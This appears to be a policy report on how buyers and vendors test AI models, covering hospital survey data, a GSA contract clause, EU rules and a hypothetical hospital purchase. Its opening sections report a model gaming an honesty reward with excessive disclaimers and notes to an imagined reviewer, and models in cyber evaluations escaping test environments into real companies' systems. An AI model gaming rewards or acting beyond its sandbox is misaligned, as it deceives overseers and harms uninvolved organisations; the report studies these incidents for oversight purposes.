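Anthropic's staff had also caught a fault in Mythos Preview during its training. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the model began to write notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer. It also added excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks that had encouraged this behaviour. A customer might have noticed that the finished model added too many caveats, but couldn't have found the cause or undone the training.

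Internal review also missed faults. Staff sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. Some training runs accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide its thinking. In April, Anthropic paused changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them.

### Tests that reached real systems

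Testing can itself harm people who have no part in it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal test of hacking ability had escaped their isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI had turned off its usual filters for the test. The models also entered customers' environments on other AI infrastructure services, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026).

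*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found that models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Irregular, the security firm that also tested Astra, had run the test environment, and a misunderstanding between the two companies had left it connected to the internet. The models had been told that they had no internet access, so they mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

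Meta disclosed a similar incident, in which a model altered an unidentified company's internal systems. CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* quotes Irregular as saying that the same fault in the test environment caused it. One mistake by a third-party evaluator can therefore affect several vendors' tests.

*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a test in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the test within about an hour. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, partly because a person outside the institute spotted and rejected the most serious attempt.

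These incidents make it harder to measure what a model can do without its safeguards. An evaluator who cuts off the internet reduces the danger but may underestimate what the model could do for an attacker who gave it internet access. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to keep the models off the internet by default, check that the task is solvable, and monitor each run so that someone can stop it. It also wants testers to give models explicit limits, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of saying that the models have no access.

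Anthropic doesn't apply these practices to customers who use models with safeguards. A hospital that sends 300 questions to a chat assistant takes little risk of this kind. The risk grows if the assistant can act, for example by cancelling appointments or messaging patients. Testing it on a simulated appointment system reduces that risk, and the contract should specify who pays if a test goes wrong.

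### Which faults become public

In August, after scanning about 481 million transcripts, Anthropic found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had reached another organisation's systems in January, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A company that had searched less thoroughly would have reported fewer incidents, so the number of known cases depends partly on how hard each company looked.

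The published validations of Epic's model came mostly from large health systems that had researchers able to run them. A small hospital may have had the same trouble with the model and published nothing about it. The cases in this section also overrepresent vendors willing to explain their mistakes in public. A vendor that has never done so may have made just as many.

Faults that testing prevented are even harder to count. Anthropic discarded the three days of training in February but described the decision in the August post, which it wrote in response to the break-ins. Vendors seldom announce that they have abandoned a model, and a hospital that rejects an assistant after testing it has little reason to publish the result. Nobody can therefore use these cases to calculate how often internal review or customers' tests succeed, or which catches more faults.

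The companies also wrote most of the accounts of their own failures. OpenAI's explanation of the flattery and Anthropic's explanation of the degraded answers are detailed and self-critical, but both depend on internal records that outsiders can't see. In August, Anthropic and the UK institute each said they planned to have METR review their test incidents independently.

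## Surveys of whether customers test the models they buy

Surveys can give a rough count of how many customers test a model at all, which published cases cannot. The best figures come from US hospitals. Each year the American Hospital Association asks them which AI tools they use and how many of those they have checked on their own patients' data. The US government helps pay for these questions. They go to each hospital's chief executive, and the person who knows most about the hospital's technology, usually the chief information officer, answers them.

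Most of the results concern predictive AI, which gives each patient a score, such as the risk of sepsis or of missing an appointment. Much less is known about generative AI, the kind used in the hospital's chat assistant.

### The first national count

In January 2025, Paige Nong, a health policy researcher at the University of Minnesota, and four colleagues published in *Health Affairs* the first national analysis of how hospitals use and test predictive models. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) is the university's summary. Of the 2,425 hospitals that answered in 2023, 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. Nong calls a tool biased if it doesn't work equally well for everyone, for example if it is accurate for patients under 55 but not for older ones.

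Hospitals tested their models more if they had higher profit margins, belonged to a health system (a group of hospitals under one organisation), or developed models themselves, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Nong's team thinks in-house developers test more because building a model and checking one take similar skills. But 79% of hospitals that used models got them from the company that supplies their electronic health records, and 24% had no other source.

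Hospitals that used models to predict risks for inpatients were more likely to report testing than those that used them for billing or outpatient follow-up. The researchers suspect that hospitals wrongly see administrative tools as low-risk. In Tradeoffs' *Lots of hospitals using AI few testing for bias* (2025), Nong gave the example of a scheduling model that predicts certain patients will miss their appointments. If the clinic double-books those patients, the ones who turn up may get only five minutes with a doctor.

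### Whether testing really increased in 2024

The government's own analysis, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of those, 82% evaluated it for accuracy, 74% evaluated it for bias, and 79% monitored or evaluated it after launch. These figures suggest a rise of 21 percentage points for accuracy and 30 for bias, from 61% and 44% a year earlier.

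Most of that rise comes from a different cut-off. The survey asks what share of its models a hospital has evaluated, and the possible answers are all, most, some, few, none and "don't know". The *Health Affairs* figures are close to the share of hospitals that answered "all" or "most". The 2024 headline figures also include hospitals that had tested only a few. Chang and colleagues publish both versions for both years:

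| Share of hospitals using predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested any models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested any models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Monitored any models after launch | Not asked | 79% |
| Monitored all or most models after launch | Not asked | 58% |

With the same cut-off in both years, the share of hospitals doing any testing barely changed. The share testing most of their models rose by 8 percentage points for accuracy and 13 for bias. This suggests that hospitals already doing some testing extended it to more of their models and few others started.

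Those smaller rises are too big to be chance if every hospital answered independently, but many probably didn't. For-profit hospitals reported the same rate for accuracy as for bias in both years (85% in 2023 and 83% in 2024), possibly because a few chains gave the same answers for all their hospitals. One chain that changed its policy or skipped a year could then move the national figure. The response rate also fell from 58% to 51%. The researchers gave more weight to the kinds of hospital that were less likely to reply, based on features such as size, ownership and region, but this weighting can't correct for hospitals that ignored the survey because they had done no testing.

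The result also depends on which hospitals are counted as model users. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same 2024 survey and found that 65.6% of model users had tested most or all of their models for accuracy, not 71%. It counted 1,752 users, including hospitals whose models weren't connected to the records system, while the government's brief counted 1,587. The 5-point gap between these two analyses of one survey is more than half the size of the reported one-year rise. Testing probably did increase, but 61% to 82% is not a reliable measure of the rise.

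In 2024, 15% of hospitals that used models answered "don't know" for accuracy, 21% for bias and 18% for monitoring. Chang and colleagues appear to have kept these hospitals in the denominator. If so, only about 3% said that they had tested none of their models for accuracy, and the rest of those without a "yes" didn't know. A hospital is unlikely to be relying on a test if its best-informed person doesn't know whether anyone ran one.

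### A widening gap between hospitals

The national average combines groups of users with large differences between them, and some of those differences grew. The table shows the share of users in each group that had tested most or all of their models.

| Type of hospital | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a health system | 66% | 76% | 46% | 62% |
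| Independent | 44% | 41% | 30% | 31% |
| Uses the largest records vendor (Epic) | 69% | 80% | 45% | 64% |
| Uses another records vendor | 53% | 52% | 42% | 45% |
| Urban | 65% | 75% | 47% | 61% |
| Rural | 57% | 60% | 37% | 50% |

Nearly all the improvement in testing for accuracy was in health systems and among Epic's customers. The gap in testing between system hospitals and independent ones grew from 22 to 35 points for accuracy and from 16 to 31 points for bias. Because the groups overlap, the table can't show whether money, staff or the vendor explains the difference.

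About 22% of independent hospitals and 21% of hospitals in systems used predictive AI in 2024 without reporting that they had tested most of it for accuracy. These figures multiply the share of each group that used predictive AI (37% of independent hospitals and 86% of system hospitals) by the share of those users that did not report such testing. Because systems include more than two-thirds of hospitals, roughly two in three of the hospitals in this position belonged to a system, and help aimed only at independent hospitals would miss them.

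Independent hospitals have fewer options. Nong says poorly funded hospitals have "two bad choices": use tools they can't validate, or avoid AI and lose whatever benefits it offers.

Money alone would not always solve this, because a small hospital may not have enough patients to test a model on. For example, a 20-bed rural hospital might admit 1,000 people a year, of whom 50 develop sepsis. If the model flags 30 of the 50, its measured detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 74%. After a year of testing, the hospital still wouldn't know whether the model catches fewer than half of its sepsis cases or nearly three-quarters. The Michigan study of Epic's sepsis model used more than 38,000 hospitalisations.

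### Generative AI

Hospitals' use of generative AI has grown much faster than research on how they test it. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the 2024 rate. But the 2024 figure, about 32%, covered only tools built into the records system, while the 77% also includes separate tools. Use of built-in tools alone nearly doubled, from 32% to 61%.

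In the same survey, the share of hospitals with predictive AI built into their records system fell from 71% in 2024 to 57% in 2025. Hospitals are unlikely to have removed that many models in a year, so the drop probably reflects changes in the survey's method. In 2025 the survey asked separately about built-in and other tools, and the researchers counted "don't know" as not using AI, whereas the 2024 analysis had left those answers out.

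In 2025, 73% of hospitals had software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes, the most common use of generative AI. About 32% had a chatbot for patients, like the assistant in this report's example, and 83% of those hospitals got it only from a source other than their records vendor. Most of them would therefore have to ask a separate supplier for evidence or produce their own.

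The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) asked each hospital what share of its generative AI tools it had tested on its own data. Richwine and colleagues analysed only the adoption data from that round, so the best national figures on testing still describe predictive models. The 2026 questionnaire repeats the question and adds one on whether hospitals use agentic AI, such as software that schedules appointments by itself.

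Even good answers about generative AI will be harder to interpret than those about predictive models. For predictive models, the questionnaire's examples of accuracy are sensitivity and specificity, the shares of sick and healthy patients that a model classifies correctly. For generative AI, its example is "usefulness of generated text". A doctor could find a summary useful because it is short and clear, without noticing that it leaves out a drug allergy.

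A hospital can check a sepsis score against what happened to the patient, although hospitals disagree about how to define sepsis. But many different discharge summaries could be acceptable for the same patient, so somebody has to decide what each one must include and then compare it with the patient's record. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reviewed 17 studies of generative AI in hospital paperwork and messaging, and found that tools with good average quality could still make serious errors and need a lot of checking by staff. A hospital that asked its doctors to rate 50 summaries could truthfully answer "yes" to the survey and still have missed serious errors.

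Critical access hospitals, which have 25 beds or fewer and are usually far from any other hospital, test AI less than other hospitals but are catching up in adopting it. In 2024, 59% of those using predictive AI had tested most or all of it for accuracy, compared with 74% of other hospitals. In 2025, after the researchers accounted for other differences, critical access hospitals were 8 percentage points less likely than others to use predictive AI, but only 3 points less likely to use generative AI, which is harder to test. The 3-point gap could be due to chance. Independent hospitals, which tested least of all, were still 16 points less likely than hospitals in systems to use generative AI on the same adjusted measure.

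### Whether testing changes what hospitals buy

Everson and colleagues come closest to providing evidence that testing affects purchases. They grouped hospitals by how many of three checks (accuracy, bias and monitoring after launch) each hospital applied to most or all of its predictive models, then looked at each group's plans for generative AI.

| Checks on predictive AI | Already used generative AI in 2024 | Planned to within a year | Later, no plans or unsure |
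|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 19% | 52% |
| One | 61% | 18% | 21% |
| Two | 55% | 21% | 24% |
| All three | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Hospitals that did all three checks were as interested in generative AI as those that did one, but more of them had yet to start using it. Among hospitals that had adopted it or planned to within a year, those doing all three were about 12 percentage points less likely to be using it already than those doing one, after adjustment for other differences. Everson and colleagues suggest that hospitals that test carefully want more evidence before they buy. That is plausible, but the data come from a single year and can't show what caused the delay. Hospitals that did no checks were also slow to adopt, probably because many had little technical capacity. A delay also doesn't show that a hospital rejected anything.

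The questionnaires cover what share of tools a hospital has evaluated, who is accountable for evaluation, and whether the hospital has the developer's information about training data and test results. They leave out how many patients a test covered, what result would have counted as a failure, and whether a bad result ever led the hospital to cancel a purchase or switch a tool off. Adding a question on that last point would take little effort, and the answers would reveal more about customer testing than another year of adoption figures.

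The form also lets a hospital count tests on data from its "hospital or health system". A rural hospital in a large system can answer "yes" because the system tested the tool at its main city hospital. Epic's sepsis model performed very differently across sites, so such a test may be a poor guide to how well the tool works for the rural hospital's patients.

Some respondents are also judging their own work. In 2024, 55% of users named a senior executive, such as the chief information officer, as accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and the same officer usually fills in the survey. Nearly three-quarters named more than one responsible party, and a quarter named four. Chang and colleagues compare this to how financial firms check their models, with front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors as separate lines of defence. But users who name four parties may have four independent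 checks, or four groups that each assume another did the work.

Nong's earlier interviews at 13 academic medical centres support the less flattering reading. Some centres had a standing committee that reviewed every AI tool, while others left the decision largely to one person. Only four described considering fairness between patient groups in their reviews. Academic medical centres usually have more expertise than most hospitals.

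Industry polls give higher numbers. UPMC Enterprises (2026), the commercial arm of a Pittsburgh health system, reports that 92% of the organisations it surveyed evaluate AI tools from other companies before using them. The methods ranged from formal protocols to small pilots and informal checks, so the 92% is best read as the share that do any checking at all before buying. Only 44% had a dedicated data platform or environment for testing. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* notes that UPMC has developed its own platform for validating such tools, so it has some interest in publicising that many organisations lack one.

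### Banks

Banks received explicit instructions to check purchased models much earlier. In its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the US Federal Reserve told banks to apply the same principles to vendors' models as to their own, to ask vendors for evidence that a product works, and to monitor its performance using the bank's own results. The Federal Reserve accepted that banks might have to adapt their methods because a vendor may refuse to reveal how its model works.

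Many British financial firms don't fully understand the AI they use, even though their industry is closely supervised. In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% said they only partly understood their AI and 34% said they understood it completely. The regulators attributed the partial understanding largely to models from other companies, which made up a third of all AI uses, up from 17% two years earlier.

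A bank could measure how often a purchased fraud detector is wrong without knowing how it works, just as the hospital can grade its assistant's answers without seeing inside the model. So the British figures don't measure how many firms tested what they bought. But they suggest that requiring customers to check models won't by itself give them the knowledge to do it well, even in a sector with money and specialist staff.

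### Relying on customers to test

Leaving testing to buyers would work best in large organisations, but even they are struggling to keep up. TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management* reports that Inova, a health system in Virginia, has about 70 AI features in use and adds 12 or more a month. If Inova wrote 300 test questions for each new feature, and a clinician took a minute to grade each answer, grading one run for 12 new features would take 60 hours a month. Writing the questions would take much longer, and every update to the 70 existing features would require another run.

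Mount Sinai in New York has more than 100 uses of AI. A dedicated team tests the higher-risk tools before launch and monitors them afterwards, and the hospital is trying out software to reduce this work. Sorting tools by risk is sensible, but it only works if hospitals judge the risks correctly, and they may be underrating those of billing and scheduling tools.

Testing by large customers may partly protect small ones. If a big health system finds a serious fault and the vendor fixes it for everyone, a rural hospital benefits without doing anything. It benefits much less if a fault appears only with its own patients or settings, or if the big system chooses another product without publishing its results.

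Nong would rather give smaller hospitals outside help. She points to the regional centres that the US government funded to help poorly resourced hospitals and clinics install electronic records. According to *International qualitative case studies of system-level approaches*, Catalonia already offers its health teams evaluation as a shared service that continues after a tool is approved, though the arrangement is still in its early stages. Pooling data across hospitals would also help with the shortage of cases. Twenty hospitals like the one with 50 sepsis patients a year would have 1,000 a year between them, enough to measure the average detection rate to within about 3 percentage points. Each hospital would still need a smaller check to see whether its own rate was far from that average.

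Until such help exists, the quality of the vendor's evidence matters most to customers who are least able to check it. Everson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about electronic records vendors, because many hospitals get their AI from them. A small hospital that can't test an assistant on 300 questions can still ask its integrator who else has tested it, how many questions they used, and how many the assistant got wrong.

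## How purchase rules and contracts use both kinds of evidence

Large buyers can require a vendor to disclose what it has tested as a condition of the contract. The US government tried this in 2026, when the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies buy through, wrote a standard clause for AI purchases (552.239-7001). The clause gives the government a claim on the vendor's documents and a right to run its own tests. GSA rewrote it twice after companies and campaigners objected.

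### The March draft

The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), let the government run automated tests at any time with its own benchmarks. The tests could cover bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else the government chose. They would run on the system as government staff used it, including its instructions and filters. The contractor had to supply the necessary tools and interfaces.

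The government would own the benchmarks and would not have to show them to the contractor, so they would be held-out tests. Agencies and contractors could renegotiate several parts of the clause for a single order, including the rules on notice of changes, but not the part on testing.

The draft also required the contractor to provide vendor evidence on request: system cards, its bias-testing methods, known limitations and performance figures. GSA asked only for existing commercial documentation, so a contractor that had done little testing would have had few documents to provide.

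The rule on changes that made a system worse had the same weakness. The contractor had seven days to report a change that weakened safeguards or made answers less truthful, and had to describe how it had evaluated the change. But the seven days began when the contractor identified the effect, and a contractor that didn't look for such effects might never identify one.

One provision worked against safety testing by prohibiting the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's own policies, although such refusals are among the main safeguards that developers test. An agency could have found in its own benchmark that a model was too willing to help with something dangerous, even though the contract required it to help. GSA removed this provision in June, according to Mondaq's *GSA Seeks Comment On Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026).

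### From the June draft to the final clause

GSA published its second draft of the clause on 17 June and the final version on 28 September. Since 19 October, GSA staff have had to include the clause in new solicitations that it covers, and they can add it to existing contracts. GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a policy that applies while the agency prepares a formal rule.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
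|---|---|---|---|
| Government's own tests | Allowed at any time | Allowed | Allowed |
| Suspending use | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Notice of planned changes | 30 days, mainly for new or changed service providers | 30 days for material changes | 30 days for material changes |
| Notice of weaker safeguards or performance | 7 days | 7 days | 7 days |
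| Accuracy and neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow detailed principles | Detailed mandatory principles | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |

The right to test therefore survived. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* quotes the final text, in which the government "reserves the right to conduct automated assessments of the LLM" on the same subjects as in March. The clause doesn't require testing, so an agency could buy a model under it and never test it. An agency that plans to test should make sure its order requires the contractor to provide a suitable interface, because typing thousands of questions into a chat window by hand is impractical.

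The power to suspend use no longer depends on a performance problem. This helps an agency that notices something alarming before it has had time to measure it. But a vendor with excellent test results can also lose the work for reasons unrelated to those results.

"Reasonable efforts" is a promise about how hard the contractor tries. If a model got 30% of an agency's questions wrong, the agency could stop using it, but to prove a breach it would probably have to show that the contractor hadn't made a reasonable attempt at accuracy. The vendor's records of its own design and testing would matter more in that dispute than the agency's benchmark score. If the agency ends the contract for cause, the contractor's liability for the cost of removing the system is capped at 25% of the order, or $500,000 on an order of $2 million.

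The clause overrides the contractor's commercial agreements (see Mondaq's 2026 comparison of the June and final texts), so terms of service that forbid benchmarks or safety research should not bind an agency that buys under it. However, the model's developer may not be a party to the contract. If the developer suspended the contractor's account after a burst of strange prompts, the agency would have a claim against the contractor but no working service.

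Contractors that build on another company's model face a similar problem with the deadlines, which The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) describes. A contractor must give 30 days' written notice before adding or replacing a model. If the provider decides to retire a version, the contractor has five business days to report this and must make its best efforts to give the agency access to the successor. The contractor can only report what its provider tells it, so the law firm Parker Poe (2026) advised contractors after the June draft to get advance notice from model providers.

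These deadlines suit planned replacements better than quiet updates. OpenAI began to withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o three days after completing its release. A contractor could have met the clause's seven-day reporting deadline after the fault was gone. An agency would have needed its own frequent tests to notice the fault in time.

The final clause also covers fewer purchases, because it applies only if the language model is a "material feature" of what the government is buying and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. A federal veterans' hospital that bought a patient assistant through GSA would probably meet both conditions, but one that bought a scheduling system that uses a language model only to tidy the wording of reminders probably wouldn't.

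### Objections from industry and civil society

Some companies objected to tests they could not see. In *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), ACT asked GSA to describe its benchmarks when it signs the contract. A vendor has a fair complaint if it can lose a contract over a standard it never knew. But if GSA handed over the questions, vendors could train their models on them. GSA could meet most of the complaint by publishing the subjects, scoring rules and pass mark while keeping the questions secret.

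The June draft offered vendors less than that. It let the government test without warning and required it to reveal its benchmarks only if it took action against a vendor for bias, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). A vendor that lost work over a safety score would have had no way to check for grading errors. In the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic, such errors explained most of an apparent gap between the two companies' models.

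Other comments were about who should carry the obligations. The Business Software Alliance (2026) asked GSA to limit the clause to developers of language models. That would have left out integrators, whose instructions, documents or filters cause many of the faults that a customer's benchmark can find. Nvidia argued that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The final clause comes close to this, since contractors must pass its requirements on only to subcontractors that handle government data.

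The contractors' association PSC (2026) asked for a phased timetable and warned that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, could not meet obligations passed down from a contract they had never signed. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) objected that the clause departed from commercial practice. It does, but ordinary commercial terms seldom suit a buyer who wants to test a model, so the departure isn't necessarily bad.

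Civil-society groups worried about what the government would test for. In FedScoop's *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supports testing for bias but objects to "unsolicited ideological content" as a criterion because the term is vague. Officials could use it to reject a vendor whose model gives answers they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the shorter final text makes such misuse less likely and welcomes the stronger power to suspend a system.

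McSherry's objection also applies to measurement. Two graders can agree on whether an answer states a dose, but they would often disagree on whether an answer is ideological, so a score for ideology would mostly depend on who did the grading. GSA could reduce the problem by publishing its grading rule with examples.

### The budget office's instructions and USAi

The duty to test comes from M-25-21, one of two memoranda on AI that the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It covers agencies' use of AI, and the other, M-25-22, covers buying it. M-25-21 sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, which strongly influences decisions about people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies have to test these systems before use under conditions like those the systems will face, write an impact assessment and monitor the systems afterwards. An agency that can't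 see a vendor's code or data has to test another way, such as by sending questions to the service and examining the answers. GSA's March draft referred to M-25-21 when it required contractors to supply information for the impact assessment.

M-25-22 directs agencies to try out proposed products before awarding a contract, where practicable, and to write contracts that let them keep checking performance. It also aims to prevent vendor lock-in. The final GSA clause serves a similar purpose by requiring contractors to export government data in standard formats. Test results are more useful to an agency that can switch vendors.

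A third memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, deals mostly with vendors' documents. It implements an executive order under which agencies may buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles". Agencies must obtain at least an acceptable use policy, a card describing the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad outputs. They can ask for more, including the results of the vendor's bias tests, but the memorandum discourages them from demanding the model's weights. An agency could meet this memorandum's requirements with vendor documents alone, which would give it little evidence of how the model performs on the agency's own work.

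Agencies can also try and compare several companies' models for free on USAi, a platform GSA opened in August 2025. Earlier that month, GSA was running an internal chatbot, GSAi, with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, wanted to offer it to other agencies to help them "make better buying decisions", according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*.

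A small agency can use USAi to ask four models the same 100 questions without signing four contracts. This comparison can help the agency narrow its choices, but it covers the models as GSA has set them up, so the agency still has to test the finished product it intends to buy.

### The EU's rules for buyers

Under Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, a buyer that deploys a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. Public bodies must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they first use most of these systems. The provider must test the system against measures and thresholds fixed in advance. A buyer could meet its own duties without running a benchmark before the purchase, although monitoring the system afterwards would be hard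 without some test of its own.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An assistant that answers questions about appointments and surgery leaflets is probably not high-risk. It might become so if it began to decide which patients need emergency care, so the hospital has another reason to watch how patients use it.

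Public buyers in the EU can also use model contract clauses, which a group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission updated in March 2025. The clauses are voluntary and come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. They turn the Act's requirements into contractual obligations for the supplier, for example on risk management, documentation and testing before delivery, and let the buyer audit the supplier.

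The European clauses mostly let a buyer check how the supplier works, while the GSA clause lets the buyer check what the system does. An audit might show that a supplier had never tested its assistant in Portuguese, a gap that a buyer running only benchmarks might not have thought to look for. The buyer would still need a benchmark, perhaps of 50 Portuguese questions, to learn whether the answers were wrong and how serious the gap was.

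### Contract terms that make testing usable

The hospital in the example can't impose a standard clause on a cloud company, but it can negotiate with its integrator. The integrator may be unable to keep some promises because it depends on the terms of the host and the developer. Before accepting a promise, the hospital should ask to see the host's terms on the same subject.

The hospital needs written permission to run both ordinary benchmarks and deliberate attacks, with agreed accounts and dates so that nobody mistakes the tests for abuse. It should also ask the integrator to promise that authorised testing will not lead to a suspension. GSA's standard terms for commercial products offer a model. Under them, a supplier may not suspend the government's rights on its own initiative except as the contract allows (Koses, 2026, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response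 to Executive Order 14275*).

A contract may also restrict whether a customer can publish its test results. Database companies began to forbid customers to publish benchmark results in the 1980s, after the computer scientist David DeWitt published a comparison in which Oracle did badly, and lawyers still call such terms DeWitt clauses. Some cloud companies now allow publication if the customer includes enough detail for others to repeat the test. The hospital could offer the vendor 30 days before publication to correct errors and fix faults. Publishing brings the hospital little benefit, but a rural hospital that can't afford to test might learn what a larger one found.

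Hosts commonly sell both a dated version of a model, which stays the same until they retire it, and a general name that points to the newest version. The contract should name the dated version and bar the integrator from changing the assistant's instructions, filters or documents without notice. If the service were completely frozen, however, the integrator couldn't quickly block a newly discovered jailbreak. The GSA clause has separate rules for emergency changes, and the hospital can likewise let the integrator make urgent safety fixes at once and report them within a day or so.

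**Notice, testing and exit rights.** Notice of a change is useful only if the hospital has time to test the new version and can act on the result. The 30 days in the GSA clause are enough to run a benchmark of a few hundred questions. If the new version fails, the hospital should be allowed to stay on the old one until it is retired, or to leave without a penalty and take its documents and conversation records in a standard format. The GSA clause also requires contractors to delete government data when the contract ends, including copies in backups and in any model they have trained on it.

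**The vendor's evidence.** The hospital should ask for the test results behind any safety claim that influenced its choice, including the number of cases, the definition of a failure, the model version tested and whether the safeguards were on. An integrator that advertises "99% safe answers" may have tested only 100 questions on a model it no longer uses. The contract should also require the integrator to report corrections to these results, since OpenAI changed Astra's health score 19 days after the model's release.

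**Notice of a faulty test.** A past test can turn out to be worthless. A commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, considers a buyer whose outside tester discovers months later that it misconfigured the test environment. The columnist was writing about this year's escapes from test environments, but the problem applies to any purchased test. If a specialist firm tested the hospital's assistant and later found that some of its runs had bypassed the filters, the hospital would need to know whether its own test was affected.

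The columnist proposes that testers keep a dated record of each run, including the test software version, the network rules, and the model and safeguards as they ran. A tester would have to notify every customer whose runs used a faulty setup, even if it found the fault during another customer's test. Customers could also ask the tester to check their older runs for the same fault. This is one person's proposal, and there is no evidence yet of how it works in practice, but a tester that already keeps good records could agree to it with little extra work.

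Vendors can also change the contract after the sale. Under the GSA terms that Koses sets out, a supplier can revise its commercial agreement on its own only if the change isn't material. It needs the government's signature if the new terms would raise prices, lower the level of service or limit the government's rights. A private buyer without such a rule could negotiate permission to test and then lose it when the vendor next updates its online terms.

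### One purchase from first documents to first update

In a hypothetical purchase with invented numbers, twelve integrators offer the hospital a patient assistant. The hospital sends each of them the same short list of questions about the model and version, the host, the filters, the use of patients' data, and permission to test. Four remain after the hospital rules out two that can't say which version they use, three that reserve the right to train on conversations, one that can't confirm that the content filters work on its interface, and two that forbid testing.

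The hospital decides this step from the vendors' documents. A written refusal or a missing answer is reliable evidence against a product, though the documents are much weaker evidence in its favour. The hospital also reads the system cards of the underlying models for risks it can't test, such as help with weapons. It checks whether outsiders examined the models and how deep their access was, for which the assurance levels described earlier are a useful scale.

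The hospital then tests each of the four assistants on the 300 patient questions, the 40 written emergencies and the 100 harmless questions that look risky. This produces 1,760 answers, or about 29 hours of pharmacists' time at a minute each. Under limits the hospital has already set, an assistant may break the rules on no more than 6 patient questions, which matches the phone staff's 2% rate. It may not fail any of the emergencies or refuse more than 10 of the harmless questions.

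| Result | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules broken (of 300 patient questions) | 3 | 5 | 19 | 2 |
| Emergencies failed (of 40) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmless questions refused (of 100) | 9 | 4 | 6 | 3 |

The private benchmark decides this step. C fails clearly, although 14 of its 19 failures come from one outdated leaflet that the integrator could replace in an afternoon. D has the best scores on everything else, but it told a patient who had mentioned taking a whole packet of tablets to ring the pharmacy in the morning. The hospital could let either integrator fix its product and retest it on new cases, but it doesn't because two other products have already passed.

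A's and B's scores are too close for the benchmark to show which is better, so the hospital compares the contracts. A's integrator uses a general model name and can't promise notice of changes, because its host doesn't promise any. B's integrator agrees to a dated version, 30 days' notice of planned changes, and a right to end the contract if a new version fails. The hospital picks B. If it had looked only at the scores, it might have chosen A for a difference of two questions, without being able to tell a month later whether that score still applied.

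B's assistant then goes live in stages. Staff use it for two weeks and try to break it. After that, the website offers it to one visitor in ten for four weeks. At 200 questions a day across the whole site, that is about 560 real questions, and a pharmacist can read all the answers in a little over nine hours. The hospital commits in writing beforehand to switch the assistant off if even one answer tells a patient to stop a medicine, and to delay the wider launch if there are more than 11 broken rules (2%).

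Real conversations now outweigh the benchmark if the two disagree, because the 300 questions came from phone calls and patients may type things they wouldn't say to a receptionist. If many visitors ask about pregnancy, which the benchmark hardly covers, the hospital should add such questions to its set before it opens the assistant to everyone. After the full launch, the pharmacist reads a random sample of 50 answers a week, since reading all of a week's answers would take more than 23 hours.

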